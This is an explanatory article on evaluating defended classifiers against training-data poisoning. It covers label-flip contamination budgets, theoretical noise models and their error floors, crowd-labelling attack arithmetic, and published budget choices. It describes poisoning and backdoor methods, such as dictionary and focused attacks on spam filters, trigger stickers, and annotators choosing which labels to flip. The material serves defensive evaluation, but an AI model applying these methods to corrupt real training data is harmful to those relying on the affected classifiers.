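# Evaluating defended classifiers: contamination budgets and attackers who know the defence

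## Background: classifiers trained on labels an attacker can change

A classifier learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that someone has already labelled. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and a malware detector learns from files that analysts have marked as harmful or harmless. Anyone who can change some of those labels can make the classifier learn the wrong thing. Some defences screen the training data before learning starts, and others change the learning procedure so that a few bad examples count for less. To test a defence, an evaluator corrupts part of the training data as an attacker would, trains the defended classifier on the result, and measures how many more mistakes it makes. The outcome depends heavily on how much data the simulated attacker may corrupt and on whether the attacker takes the defence into account when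 planning the corruption.

### What a classifier learns from its labels

A binary classifier sorts items into two categories. Its training set is a list of examples, each consisting of an item's features and a label. The features are numbers that describe the item, and the label is the category somebody assigned to it. In a spam filter, one feature might be 1 when the message contains the word "invoice" and 0 when it does not.

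Training searches for the classifier that best fits the labels. The loss measures how far the classifier's answers are from those labels. Test error is the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training. An attacker who tampers with the training set wants a classifier with fairly low loss on the corrupted labels but high test error on new, correctly labelled data.

The linear support vector machine, or SVM, is an old and simple classifier, and many studies of flipped labels use it as their test case. It gives every feature a weight and adds up a score:

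g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of one message, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and w₀ is a constant. The classifier labels a message as spam if its score is above zero and as legitimate if its score is below zero. Training sets the weights so that, as far as possible, every spam message scores at least +1 and every legitimate one at most −1. It also keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide margin between the two groups. If a message misses its threshold, the size of the miss is added to the loss; otherwise the message adds nothing.

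Suppose a legitimate message scores −3. This is below the −1 required of legitimate messages, so its loss is zero. An attacker then changes its label to spam without changing the text, which is called a label flip. With the same weights, the message is now 4 short of the +1 required of spam, and training can reduce that loss only by changing the weights to score such messages closer to spam. This also moves legitimate messages that use the same words towards the spam side.

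### How outsiders come to control labels

Labels are expensive because a person usually has to look at each item. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of attacks on training data, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe that many organisations cannot afford to collect and label data themselves, so they take it from outside sources that may be compromised. One such source is crowd work, where a company pays strangers on the internet a small sum per label. A worker can flip a label by answering wrongly on purpose, which takes no technical skill.

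Large mail services get free labels when users report a message as spam or mark it as not spam, but spammers have accounts too and can submit false labels. Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported masses of spam as "not spam" to push Gmail's filter in their favour. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He advised preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, for instance by capping how many examples each user may contribute. Such a cap limits how many labels an attacker with a given number of accounts can flip.

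An attacker has less control over labels when users have no motive to lie. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) considers SpamBayes, a free filter that individuals and small organisations train on their own mail. These users are unlikely to mislabel messages to spoil their own filter, so an attacker has to trick them. They are more likely to mark a legitimate message as spam, if someone has scrambled it and added spam-like elements, than to mark spam as legitimate. A test of SpamBayes in which the attacker freely flips labels in both directions would therefore simulate an unlikely attacker. Huang and colleagues add that web mail is different because many of its account holders may be malicious.

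Malware checkers often learn from files that strangers upload. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the uploader normally chooses the file while somebody else supplies the label, commonly by running antivirus signatures over it. An attacker can still corrupt labels indirectly, by uploading harmless files built to set off those signatures. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had planted false positives on the file-checking site VirusTotal to poison its competitors' products. Kaspersky denied it. In a cruder, more direct attack reported by Cinà and colleagues, a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's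 image search.

### Flips, added poison, backdoors and altered inputs

Poisoning is any tampering with training data that aims to change what the model learns. Its simplest form is a label flip, which changes an example's label but not its features. Vassilev and colleagues also apply "label flipping" to newly generated examples with wrong labels, whereas Cinà and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that change only labels. The narrower definition is more useful for evaluation because an attacker who can only relabel cannot place examples where they would do the most harm.

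An attacker may instead add examples, and these need not carry false labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues trained SpamBayes on spam messages containing an English dictionary of 98,568 words, all correctly labelled as spam. The filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began sending legitimate mail to the spam and "unsure" folders. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 of the dictionary messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. A defence that looks only for wrong labels would not have detected them.

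A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might add training images of stop signs that bear a small sticker and label them "speed limit". The trained classifier then labels ordinary stop signs correctly but labels those with the sticker "speed limit". Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on untampered test data, barely changes. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, measures how well the backdoor works. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the inputs.

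Evasion attacks change test inputs without affecting training. For example, a spammer can misspell suspicious words to get a message past a trained filter without changing the filter itself.

Poisoning attackers also have different goals. The dictionary attack aimed to reduce the filter's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which aimed to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending spam full of words the bid would probably use. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets, though this took 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000.

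Test error is a poor way to detect targeted poisoning, because one misclassified message among thousands barely changes the average. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack on overall accuracy usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, but they describe targeted poisoning as notoriously challenging to defend against. An evaluator concerned with specific targets has to measure error on those targets.

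### Describing the attacker

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposes that evaluators describe a particular attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, because they cannot simulate attackers in general. It assumes that this attacker acts rationally, so the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem.

The attacker's goal is a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights, and any feedback from sending queries. Capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data or only the test inputs, whether the attack changes the proportions of the two classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features can change and how far. An attacker who flips labels aims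 to raise test error, might know the algorithm and the whole training set, and can relabel examples, perhaps in one class only, up to a maximum number called the contamination budget.

How much knowledge to grant the attacker is a matter of judgement. One guide is Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that designers of learning systems should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are more willing to treat the training data as partly secret, since other safeguards often protect it, and they warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a test too pessimistic.

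The NIST taxonomy describes much the same ground in newer words.

| | Biggio and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training data | causative attack | poisoning attack, at the training stage |
| Acting only on the finished classifier | exploratory attack | deployment-stage attack, such as evasion |
| Harm | integrity, availability or privacy violation | integrity violation, availability breakdown, privacy compromise |
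| Knowledge | five components, specified one by one | white-box, gray-box or black-box |
| Control over labels | no separate entry | "label limit", a capability of its own |

"Integrity" has a slightly different meaning in the two schemes. In the 2014 scheme, an attack that lets malicious items through violates integrity, however many items it affects. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by how much of the model's behaviour they affect. Availability attacks degrade the model on all samples, while integrity attacks change its answers on a small chosen set. A campaign to get all spam past a filter is therefore an integrity violation in the 2014 scheme but does not fit neatly into either of the newer categories.

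How these definitions treat defences matters more for testing. The 2014 list of five items of attacker knowledge has no separate item for defences, such as a filter that removes suspicious examples before training, so a reader has to count them as part of the learning algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues extend "white-box" to cover adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defences in place. The label alone can therefore mislead, because an author may use "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about its defence. Readers can tell which meaning is intended only from an itemised list of what the attacker knew.

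### Testing at design time and reading a security curve

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to run such simulations before putting a classifier into use. Designers usually estimate error by testing on a held-out part of the collected data. This assumes that future data will resemble past data, but attackers try to make it different. If designers wait for real attacks before patching the system, it remains vulnerable to each new attack until they fix it.

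Their spam experiment shows what a test at design time can add. They built eight filters from two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes. All eight performed almost the same on ordinary mail, so a designer could have picked any of them. The filters' results differed once simulated spammers could alter a set number of words in each message. A logistic regression (another linear classifier) with a vocabulary of 20,000 words clearly outperformed the rest at every attack strength.

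The standard way to present such results for poisoning is a security curve, which plots test error or attack success against the contamination budget. The value at budget zero is what an ordinary evaluation would report. The rest of the curve shows how steeply the damage grows with the budget, and plotting two classifiers together shows any budget at which their curves cross. Some papers plot accuracy instead, so their curves fall as the budget grows.

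The performance curves of two classifiers can cross at a very low level of contamination. Biggio and colleagues trained an intrusion detector on 20,000 packets of normal web traffic to flag anything unlike them, then added increasing numbers of packets with the same byte frequencies as real intrusions. They compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector's model of normal traffic fits individual training packets. The tighter setting was slightly better without poison, but it was already worse when poison made up about 1% of the training set. The looser setting's performance barely changed until poison passed 30%. The choice between them depends on whether a real attacker could poison 1% of the training set, which these results cannot establish.

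Each curve also depends on both the classifier and the attack. Biggio and Roli show two curves for the same handwritten-digit classifier, one under random label flips and one under poisoning optimised to raise the error. A flat curve can mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is weak, so it matters whether the attack was adaptive or a baseline chosen without reference to the defence.

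For attacks on test inputs, Biggio and Roli write that a complete curve should provide assurance that performance will not drop by more than δ if the change to the input stays within a limit ε. The equivalent claim for poisoning is that error stays below a stated level against attackers with stated abilities and a stated budget. For example, the claim might be that an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the data filter, and can flip up to 3% of the training labels, cannot push test error above 8%. One attack within those limits that produces 9% error refutes the claim, while failed attacks, however many, support it only to the extent that they were good attacks.

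## What a contamination budget limits

Suppose a vendor states that an attacker with a 5% contamination budget cannot push a spam filter's test error above 8%. The 5% might be a share of the original training set, or of the set after the attacker has added to it. It might count labels that the attacker chose, or labels that came under the attacker's control by chance. In the worst case, an attacker who chooses which 5% of the labels to corrupt can force an error of 10%, whereas random flips of 5% of the labels need not raise a learner's error at all if it has enough data.

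### A cap on the number of changed labels

Let the training set have n examples with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and let z₁ to zₙ be the labels after the attack. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, let the attacker choose any new labels that satisfy one constraint:

(number of examples i with zᵢ ≠ yᵢ) ≤ L

The contamination budget can be given as a count, L, or as a share of the n samples, η = L/n. With n = 1,000 and L = 50, η is 5%, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways for the attacker to choose which 50 samples to contaminate.

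The budget is an upper limit, and the attacker may leave part of it unused. Every attack available with 30 flips is also available with 50, so the worst possible damage cannot decrease as the budget grows. If a measured security curve shows error falling at a larger budget by more than chance variation between runs can explain, a stronger attack than the simulated one exists at that budget.

Xiao and colleagues fix the budget L before the attack. An evaluator who chooses L after seeing the results can pick a value that favours either defence if their security curves cross. Publishing the whole curve helps only if the evaluator also fixed its range in advance, because readers can't see a crossing that lies just beyond the end of the curve.

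The budget also has to be the same for every attack and defence in a comparison. If one attack can flip 50 labels and another can flip 30, the difference in damage may come from the extra 20 flips. It is easier to make the budgets unequal by mistake when comparing defences. Suppose a filter discards 200 of 1,000 training examples, including 30 of the 50 with flipped labels. The remaining set has 20 flipped labels among 800, or 2.5%. The attacker's budget was still 5%, and the filter reduced the contamination to 2.5%. An evaluator who sets the budget at 5% of the examples left after filtering would allow 40 flips against this defence and 50 against one that discards nothing.

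### Flips, additions and unequal costs

When an attacker adds examples, a contamination percentage is ambiguous because it can be measured against either the clean set or the final set. If an attacker adds 30 examples to a clean set of 1,000, the poison is 3% of the clean set but about 2.9% of the final set. The difference is trivial here but grows with the budget. Adding 50% of the clean set's size makes the poison a third of the final set, and adding 100% makes it half.

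Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, avoid the ambiguity by defining η as a share of the final set. Their attacker may add ηn/(1−η) examples, rounded down. They define separate budgets for removing up to ηn examples and for changing up to ηn of them. Each change counts once against its budget, although it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

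Flipping a label removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one. Suppose ten training messages have identical features and all carry the correct label, "legitimate". A learner that takes a local vote counts ten votes to none. One flip makes it nine to one, a lead of eight. Adding one copy labelled "spam" instead makes it ten to one, a lead of nine. The attacker therefore needs five flips or ten additions to force a tie.

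An attacker who adds examples also chooses their features, so flips are not more powerful than additions in general. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes depended on that choice. Fifty flips and fifty additions are different budgets because each allows changes to the training data that the other does not.

Costs can differ between flips as well. Xiao and colleagues assume that every flip costs the attacker the same. A more general budget gives each flip a price cᵢ and caps the total:

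(sum of cᵢ over the flipped examples) ≤ B

For a mail service, relabelling a spam message as legitimate might use 1 unit of the budget, because the spammer can do it from an ordinary account. Relabelling a legitimate message as spam might use 5, because the spammer has to trick its recipient. With B = 50, the attacker can make 50 flips of the first kind, 10 of the second, or a mixture such as 25 and 5.

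A test with L = 50 and equal costs includes attacks that exceed this spammer's budget, such as flipping the labels of 50 legitimate messages. Since each flip costs at least 1, a defence that withstands every set of 50 flips also withstands the spammer. But a defence may withstand every attack within the spammer's budget and still fail against someone who can flip any 50 labels, such as an insider with access to the database.

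### Who picks the corrupted examples

Learning theory has several standard models of corrupted data, which differ mainly in who picks the examples. They all use the setting of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown true rule, from a known class of possible rules, gives every item its correct label. The learner receives randomly drawn examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule whose error is below some target ε.

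*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the mildest model, random classification noise. Each label is independently wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from the results of inspectors' luggage searches. A search occasionally misses a hidden stash, so the official learns from a wrong label.

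Such errors do not stop a learner from finding the true rule. Take a candidate rule that gives the wrong answer on a share d of items. It disagrees with a training label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore

d(1−η) + (1−d)η = η + d(1−2η)

With η = 5%, the true rule disagrees with 5% of the labels on average, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 14%. Given enough examples, the rule that fits the labels best will therefore be very close to the true one. The difference in disagreement between good and bad rules disappears only as η approaches one half. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the best-fitting rule can take impractically long, so their general result is about whether the data contain enough information to learn the rule, not how quickly it can be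 learned.

Malicious noise is a harsher model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. Kearns and Li worked out its limits in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each example has probability η of being given to the attacker, who may replace it with anything, features and label included. The attacker knows the true rule, the distribution of items and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power, but can't choose which examples to replace because they are selected at random.

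Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) removed that restriction in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. Their attacker sees the whole clean sample, chooses which examples to corrupt, and can replace them with anything. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, describes the extra power as the ability to erase clean examples. A nasty attacker can remove the examples that would have corrected a mistake, whereas a malicious attacker has to leave most of them in place.

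In nasty classification noise, the label-only version, the attacker still picks the examples but may change only their labels. This is the theoretical model closest to the label-flip budget, differing only in how changed labels are counted.

Bshouty and colleagues use a binomial budget, in which the number of corrupted examples varies like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For n = 1,000 and η = 5%, it averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so it usually lies between 36 and 64. Xiao and colleagues use a fixed-count budget, in which the limit is 50 every time. The term "nasty noise" can refer to either kind of budget, because Shen defines it with a fixed share, as do Blanc, Lange and colleagues.

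Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a binomial budget constrains only the overall distribution of the count. The attacker can therefore save the large counts for vulnerable samples and use the small counts on the rest. This matters little in large training sets, because the standard deviation of the corrupted fraction shrinks from 0.7 percentage points at n = 1,000 to 0.07 at n = 100,000. With 100 training examples it is about 2 points, which is large relative to a 5% budget.

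### How 5% of the labels can force 10% error

Bshouty and colleagues proved that, under nasty noise, no learner can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class of rules. As retold in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the proof needs only one very common item.

Suppose n = 1,000, η = 5%, and one message, x*, makes up 10% of all mail. Two rules are possible, and they differ only on x*, which is legitimate under the first and spam under the second. About 100 of the 1,000 training examples are copies of x*, and all of them are correctly labelled before the attack.

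The attacker flips the labels on half of the copies of x*. The training set then contains about 50 copies labelled "legitimate" and 50 labelled "spam", whichever label is correct. Nothing else in the training set distinguishes the two rules, and more data of the same kind would not help. A deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same message, must give x* one label. If the other label is correct, the rule is wrong on 10% of all mail, although the attacker has changed only 5% of the labels.

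This argument is exact under the binomial budget. Each training example has a 10% chance of being x*, and the attacker flips each copy's label with probability one half, so the number of flips follows a binomial distribution with a rate of 5%. An attacker with a fixed budget of 50 flips sometimes has too few. If x* appears 110 times, 50 flips leave 60 true labels and 50 false ones, and a majority vote recovers the true label. The attack works in nearly every sample if the attacker chooses an item slightly rarer than 10%, so for large n the floor is almost the same.

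A simple learner comes close to this floor by picking the rule in its class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. After at most 50 flips, the true rule disagrees with at most 50 labels, so the chosen rule does too. The two rules can therefore differ on at most 100 of the 1,000 examples, a fraction of 2η. With enough data, this limit also approximately holds for the error on new messages. The argument requires the true rule to be in the class and the learner to find the best-fitting rule, which may be computationally infeasible.

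The floor is a worst case over possible truths and distributions, so it does not predict that flipping 5% of the labels in a given data set will produce 10% error. It is useful for checking broad claims. For a deterministic classifier, the floor against a 5% attacker is 10%, so guaranteeing an error below 8% against every such attacker requires an assumption about the data, such as that no single ambiguous item is very common. Against a 3% attacker the floor is 6%, so the same guarantee is at least possible.

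Under malicious noise the attacker has a harder job. The coin tosses hand over about 50 random examples and leave 950 clean ones. The attacker can turn all 50 into copies of x* with the false label, but cannot touch the true copies among the 950. If x* makes up 10% of mail, about 95 true copies remain and outvote the false ones. The attacker can force a tie only if x* accounts for about 50 of the 950 clean examples, or 5.3%. In general the tie requires a share m of items with (1−η)m = η, which gives a floor of

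m = η/(1−η)

Kearns and Li use four items instead of one and treat positive and negative examples separately, but their proof relies on the same balance. They state the result as a limit on the noise rate, which must be below ε/(1+ε) to reach an error below ε. For more than 90% accuracy, less than about 9% of the examples can be malicious.

Kearns and Li proved the floor of η/(1−η) for malicious errors, where an attacker writes the corrupted examples. They contrast this with random classification noise, under which learners can tolerate any rate below one half. The introduction to the paper by Xiao and colleagues mistakenly attributes the η/(1−η) floor to stochastic label noise. It attributes a floor of 2η to adversarial label noise.

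### Classifiers that toss a coin

Both floors assume a deterministic rule. A randomised rule can label x* by a fair coin toss each time it appears. It is then wrong on half the copies whichever label is correct, and its error in the 2η example falls from 10% to 5%. An early paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, showed that randomised rules can tolerate slightly more malicious noise than deterministic rules can. Blanc (2026) worked out the best achievable error for each model.

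| Model | Best deterministic rule | Best randomised rule | At η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | no floor | no floor | none |
| Malicious noise | η/(1−η) | half of η/(1−η) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution known | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

The two middle rows for nasty noise differ because the attacker can change how often each item appears in the training set, which an attacker limited to changing labels cannot do. A learner that knows the true distribution can detect that some items have become too common. Blanc shows that a clean sample of unlabelled items, which is often easy to collect, is enough to detect this.

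A coin toss is an odd remedy for a spam filter. It halves the worst-case average error, but the message x* is then delivered on some days and blocked on others. Very common items are also the easiest to check by hand. Blanc notes that they are the only obstacle to converting a randomised rule into a deterministic one with nearly the same error. A deterministic classifier can therefore get below the 2η floor on data without heavy repetition.

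Randomisation also makes the choice of attacker matter more. Among deterministic rules, picking the one that best fits the labels gives the lowest guaranteed error under malicious noise, nasty noise and label-only nasty noise. Blanc proves that no single randomised learner can reach the best error under both malicious noise and label-only nasty noise, so anyone designing a randomised defence has to decide first which attacker it is for.

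### The gap between malicious and nasty noise

The floors for malicious and nasty noise differ by a factor of about two, so the choice between the models matters little for learners with unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues asked how much it matters for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and got three quite different answers.

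In the first case, the learner must work for any distribution of items. An efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be turned into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate. An error of ε under malicious noise becomes about ε(1−η) + η under nasty noise. The conversion works because removing clean examples has the same effect as changing the distribution of items, which the learner can already handle. The extra η appears because the items the attacker removed from training still turn up in the test. When ε is the deterministic floor for malicious noise, η/(1−η), the formula gives η + η, which is the 2η of Bshouty and colleagues.

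The second case fixes the distribution in advance, and the gap can then be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, there is a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

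The construction hides a key in the labels. One part of the data encodes the key, with each encoded bit repeated many times. The labels in the other part look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can add a false copy of an example that carries a key bit but can't remove the true copy, so the learner detects the contradiction and treats the bit as missing. The code still lets the learner recover the key when many bits are missing. A nasty attacker can change the bit itself, which leaves no contradiction to detect. Because the encoded keys contain very few 1s, a nasty attacker with a small budget can change them all to 0s, and the learner then can't tell one key from another.

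Blanc, Huang and colleagues call this class of rules artificial, and nobody would meet it in practice, but it rules out any general conversion factor between percentages of malicious noise and nasty noise. A result for a defence at 5% malicious noise does not imply a result at 1% nasty noise, or at 0.1%, without further argument about the learner or the data.

Their third result is one such argument. It applies to learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same item twice with opposite labels does not change the output. For these learners the gap is at most a factor of two, so a learner that tolerates malicious noise at 5% can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 2.5%. The factor comes from the same arithmetic as the local vote. To imitate one flip, a malicious attacker has to add two false copies, one to cancel the true example and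 one to replace it. Blanc, Huang and colleagues also show, again assuming one-way functions exist, that no better factor is possible in general.

The support vector machine (SVM) does not meet this condition. A contradictory pair adds a total loss of 2 when the message's score is between −1 and +1, and more outside that range. At a score of −3, for example, the copy labelled legitimate adds nothing and the copy labelled spam adds 4. The pair therefore pulls scores outside the range back towards it. Because the factor-of-two guarantee does not cover the SVM, the size of its gap remains an open question.

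The percentage in a security claim thus means little until its author says who picks the examples. In crowd work, an ordinary design decision can determine this. Suppose 20 workers each label 50 of the 1,000 messages, and one of them is dishonest. That worker controls 5% of the labels. If the platform assigns messages at random, the worker receives about 5 of the 100 copies of x*, and flipping their labels leaves about 95 true labels and 5 false ones. If workers can choose their own messages, the dishonest one can take 50 copies of x* and flip all their labels to produce the tie.

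The randomly assigned worker is weaker than even a malicious-noise attacker, who could also rewrite the messages. The nearest standard model is what Shen lists as Massart noise, in which the chance of a flipped label can vary from item to item but stays clearly below one half. Here that chance never exceeds 5%, so a majority vote would recover the truth given enough honest labels for each message. The worker who chooses freely is as powerful as a label-only nasty attacker, against whom no number of extra labels helps if the dishonest share stays at 5%.

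## How large the budget should be

For a single dishonest crowd worker, the contamination budget is that worker's share of the labels. The calculation takes more steps for most labelling projects, because they have many suppliers and some checks on their work. An evaluator who skips it can only copy a percentage from earlier papers, where the figures range from well below 1% to 100%.

### Deriving a budget from the people who supply labels

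The simplest estimate multiplies the number of hostile suppliers by the number of labels each can place in the training set. The evaluator has to estimate how many suppliers are hostile, but the number of labels per supplier follows from how the company hands out work, or from a cap on contributions per account like the one Bursztein recommended for mail services.

Suppose a company pays 200 annotators to label 10,000 messages as spam or legitimate, and 4 of the annotators are hostile and work together. If each message goes to one annotator, everyone labels 50 messages. The hostile annotators control 200 labels, so the budget is 2%.

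Now suppose the company sends each message to three annotators picked at random and keeps the majority label. If honest annotators never make mistakes, a false label needs at least two hostile annotators on the same message. There are 1,313,400 ways to pick 3 annotators from 200. Exactly two are hostile in 1,176 of these, and all three are hostile in 4. The probability of a hostile majority is

(1,176 + 4) / 1,313,400 ≈ 0.09%

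which is about 9 messages in 10,000.

Mistakes by honest annotators help the attacker. About 5.8% of messages go to one hostile annotator and two honest ones, and for these a mistake by either honest annotator makes the majority label wrong. If honest annotators independently mislabel 5% of messages, the attack adds about 61 wrong labels (0.6% of the training set) beyond those that honest mistakes would cause anyway.

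The protection from voting also depends on random assignment. Under triple labelling, each annotator handles 150 messages, so the 4 hostile ones cast 600 votes. If annotators can choose their own messages, the hostile ones can work in pairs and outvote the third annotator on 300 messages. The budget is then 3%, which is higher than without voting.

The number of hostile annotators depends partly on what an account costs. If getting an account past the company's identity checks costs an attacker $50, and the attack is worth $1,000 to them, they can afford 20 accounts. The table compares 4 and 20 hostile annotators out of 200.

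| Labelling scheme | False labels with 4 hostile | False labels with 20 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One label per message | 200 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Three labels, random assignment, no honest mistakes | about 9 (0.09%) | about 270 (2.7%) |
| Three labels, random assignment, 5% honest mistakes | about 61 (0.6%) | about 490 (4.9%) |
| Three labels, annotators choose their messages | 300 (3%) | 1,500 (15%) |

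With random assignment and no honest mistakes, five times as many hostile accounts produce 30 times as many false labels, because the attacker needs two accounts on the same message. A small error in the estimated number of hostile accounts therefore causes a large error in the budget. The evaluator should also round up the figures for random assignment, say from 0.6% to 1%, because they are averages and a budget is a maximum.

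Audits can lower the budget further. Suppose the company labels each message once, hides 10 messages with known answers in each annotator's work, and discards everything from anyone who gets one wrong. An annotator who flips every label always fails. One who flips 10% of labels at random passes 35% of the time, and four such annotators would place at most about 20 false labels instead of 200. But an honest annotator with a 5% error rate would pass only 60% of the time. If the company forgives one mistake to keep its honest annotators, an attacker who flips 10% of labels passes 74% of the time.

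For training data collected from websites, the budget depends instead on the price and size of the sites for sale, because an attacker who buys an abandoned site controls all the data collected from it.

### The percentages in published tests

Few published tests derive their budgets this way. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found no standard poisoning rate. The most common rates were 1% and 5%. About one paper in 20 used a rate of 0.5%, and about one in ten used 20%.

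The choice of budget can change which defence looks better. Abad and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and averaged the results over several attacks and network designs. At a 1% budget, the average attack success rate was 24.6% with the I-BAU defence and 36.7% with PDB. At 5% the order reversed, with 25.9% for I-BAU and 22.0% for PDB. These are the two most common budgets, and a paper that reported only one of them would have missed the reversal.

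With Spectral Signatures, a defence that filters out unusual training examples, the attack success rate was 41.4% at a budget of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%. Part of that rise may come from stronger attacks rather than a weaker filter. Readers need the attack success rate without a defence to separate the two, but Abad and colleagues note that many papers omit it. They also repeated one attack ten times at 0.5% and found that its success rate varied widely against more than half of the defences, so a single run at a small budget is weak evidence.

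Much larger budgets are common in research on federated learning, where many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model on their own data. Each client sends model updates to a central server, which combines them. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences, describes 20% hostile clients as a common benchmark. The review calls this impractical because, in a system with about 300,000 clients, it would mean 60,000 compromised devices.

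Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, propose assuming that an attacker controls 1% to 10% of clients. They object to shares of 20% to 50% because of the cost of breaking into so many devices, though they give no prices. They also object that many tests place a fixed number of attackers in every training round, whereas real servers pick clients at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of at least 4 being picked in a given round. With 10 hostile clients, 4 or more would be picked in fewer than 1% of rounds.

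Others think an attacker could control 20% of devices. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept that successful attacks typically need about that share, or 200,000 devices in a system of a million. They agree that coordinating so many devices would be costly and easy to detect, but argue that malware could infect them and let each one poison its updates independently. Their scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that the cost of an attack need not grow in proportion to the number of devices, as it would if the attacker had to break into each one separately.

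A share of clients also differs from a share of labels. Mouri and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, simulate attackers who alter the model updates directly, which gives the attackers more power than flipping labels on the same devices would. A 20% budget from this research therefore doesn't show how many labels an attacker could flip.

### What small budgets do

In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of label flips on a text-message spam filter and an Android malware detector. They trained both across many simulated devices, and the hostile devices flipped every label they held. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

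| Hostile clients | Spam filter | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 3.25 |

Bi and colleagues regard up to 5% hostile clients as practical for this kind of attack and call the effect at that level negligible. For the spam filter, almost all the damage in the table occurs at shares they consider unrealistic. The 20% result also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, which is larger than the average loss.

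The small losses at 5% came from these hostile clients flipping labels indiscriminately. An attacker who chose which labels to flip might do more damage with the same number of flips. At 5%, the 2η floor corresponds to a worst-case error of 10%.

The same budget can also harm some learners much more than others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost at most 0.7 points at any budget from 5% to 20%.

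Damage can also appear suddenly. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on a small quantum classifier that detects network attacks. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the attacks in its training data as harmless had no measurable effect on detection. At 15%, or 170 relabelled attacks, the classifier missed 38.7% of the attacks in the test set. A test that stopped at 10% would not have shown this damage.

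A small share of all labels can be a large share of one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack on an acoustic vehicle classifier changed 0.5% of the training labels by relabelling 48 trucks as cars. The classifier then labelled 95.7% of test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attack relabelled roughly one truck in six. For an attack on a single class, the evaluator should give the budget as a share of that class as well as of the whole training set.

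### Budgets near or above one half

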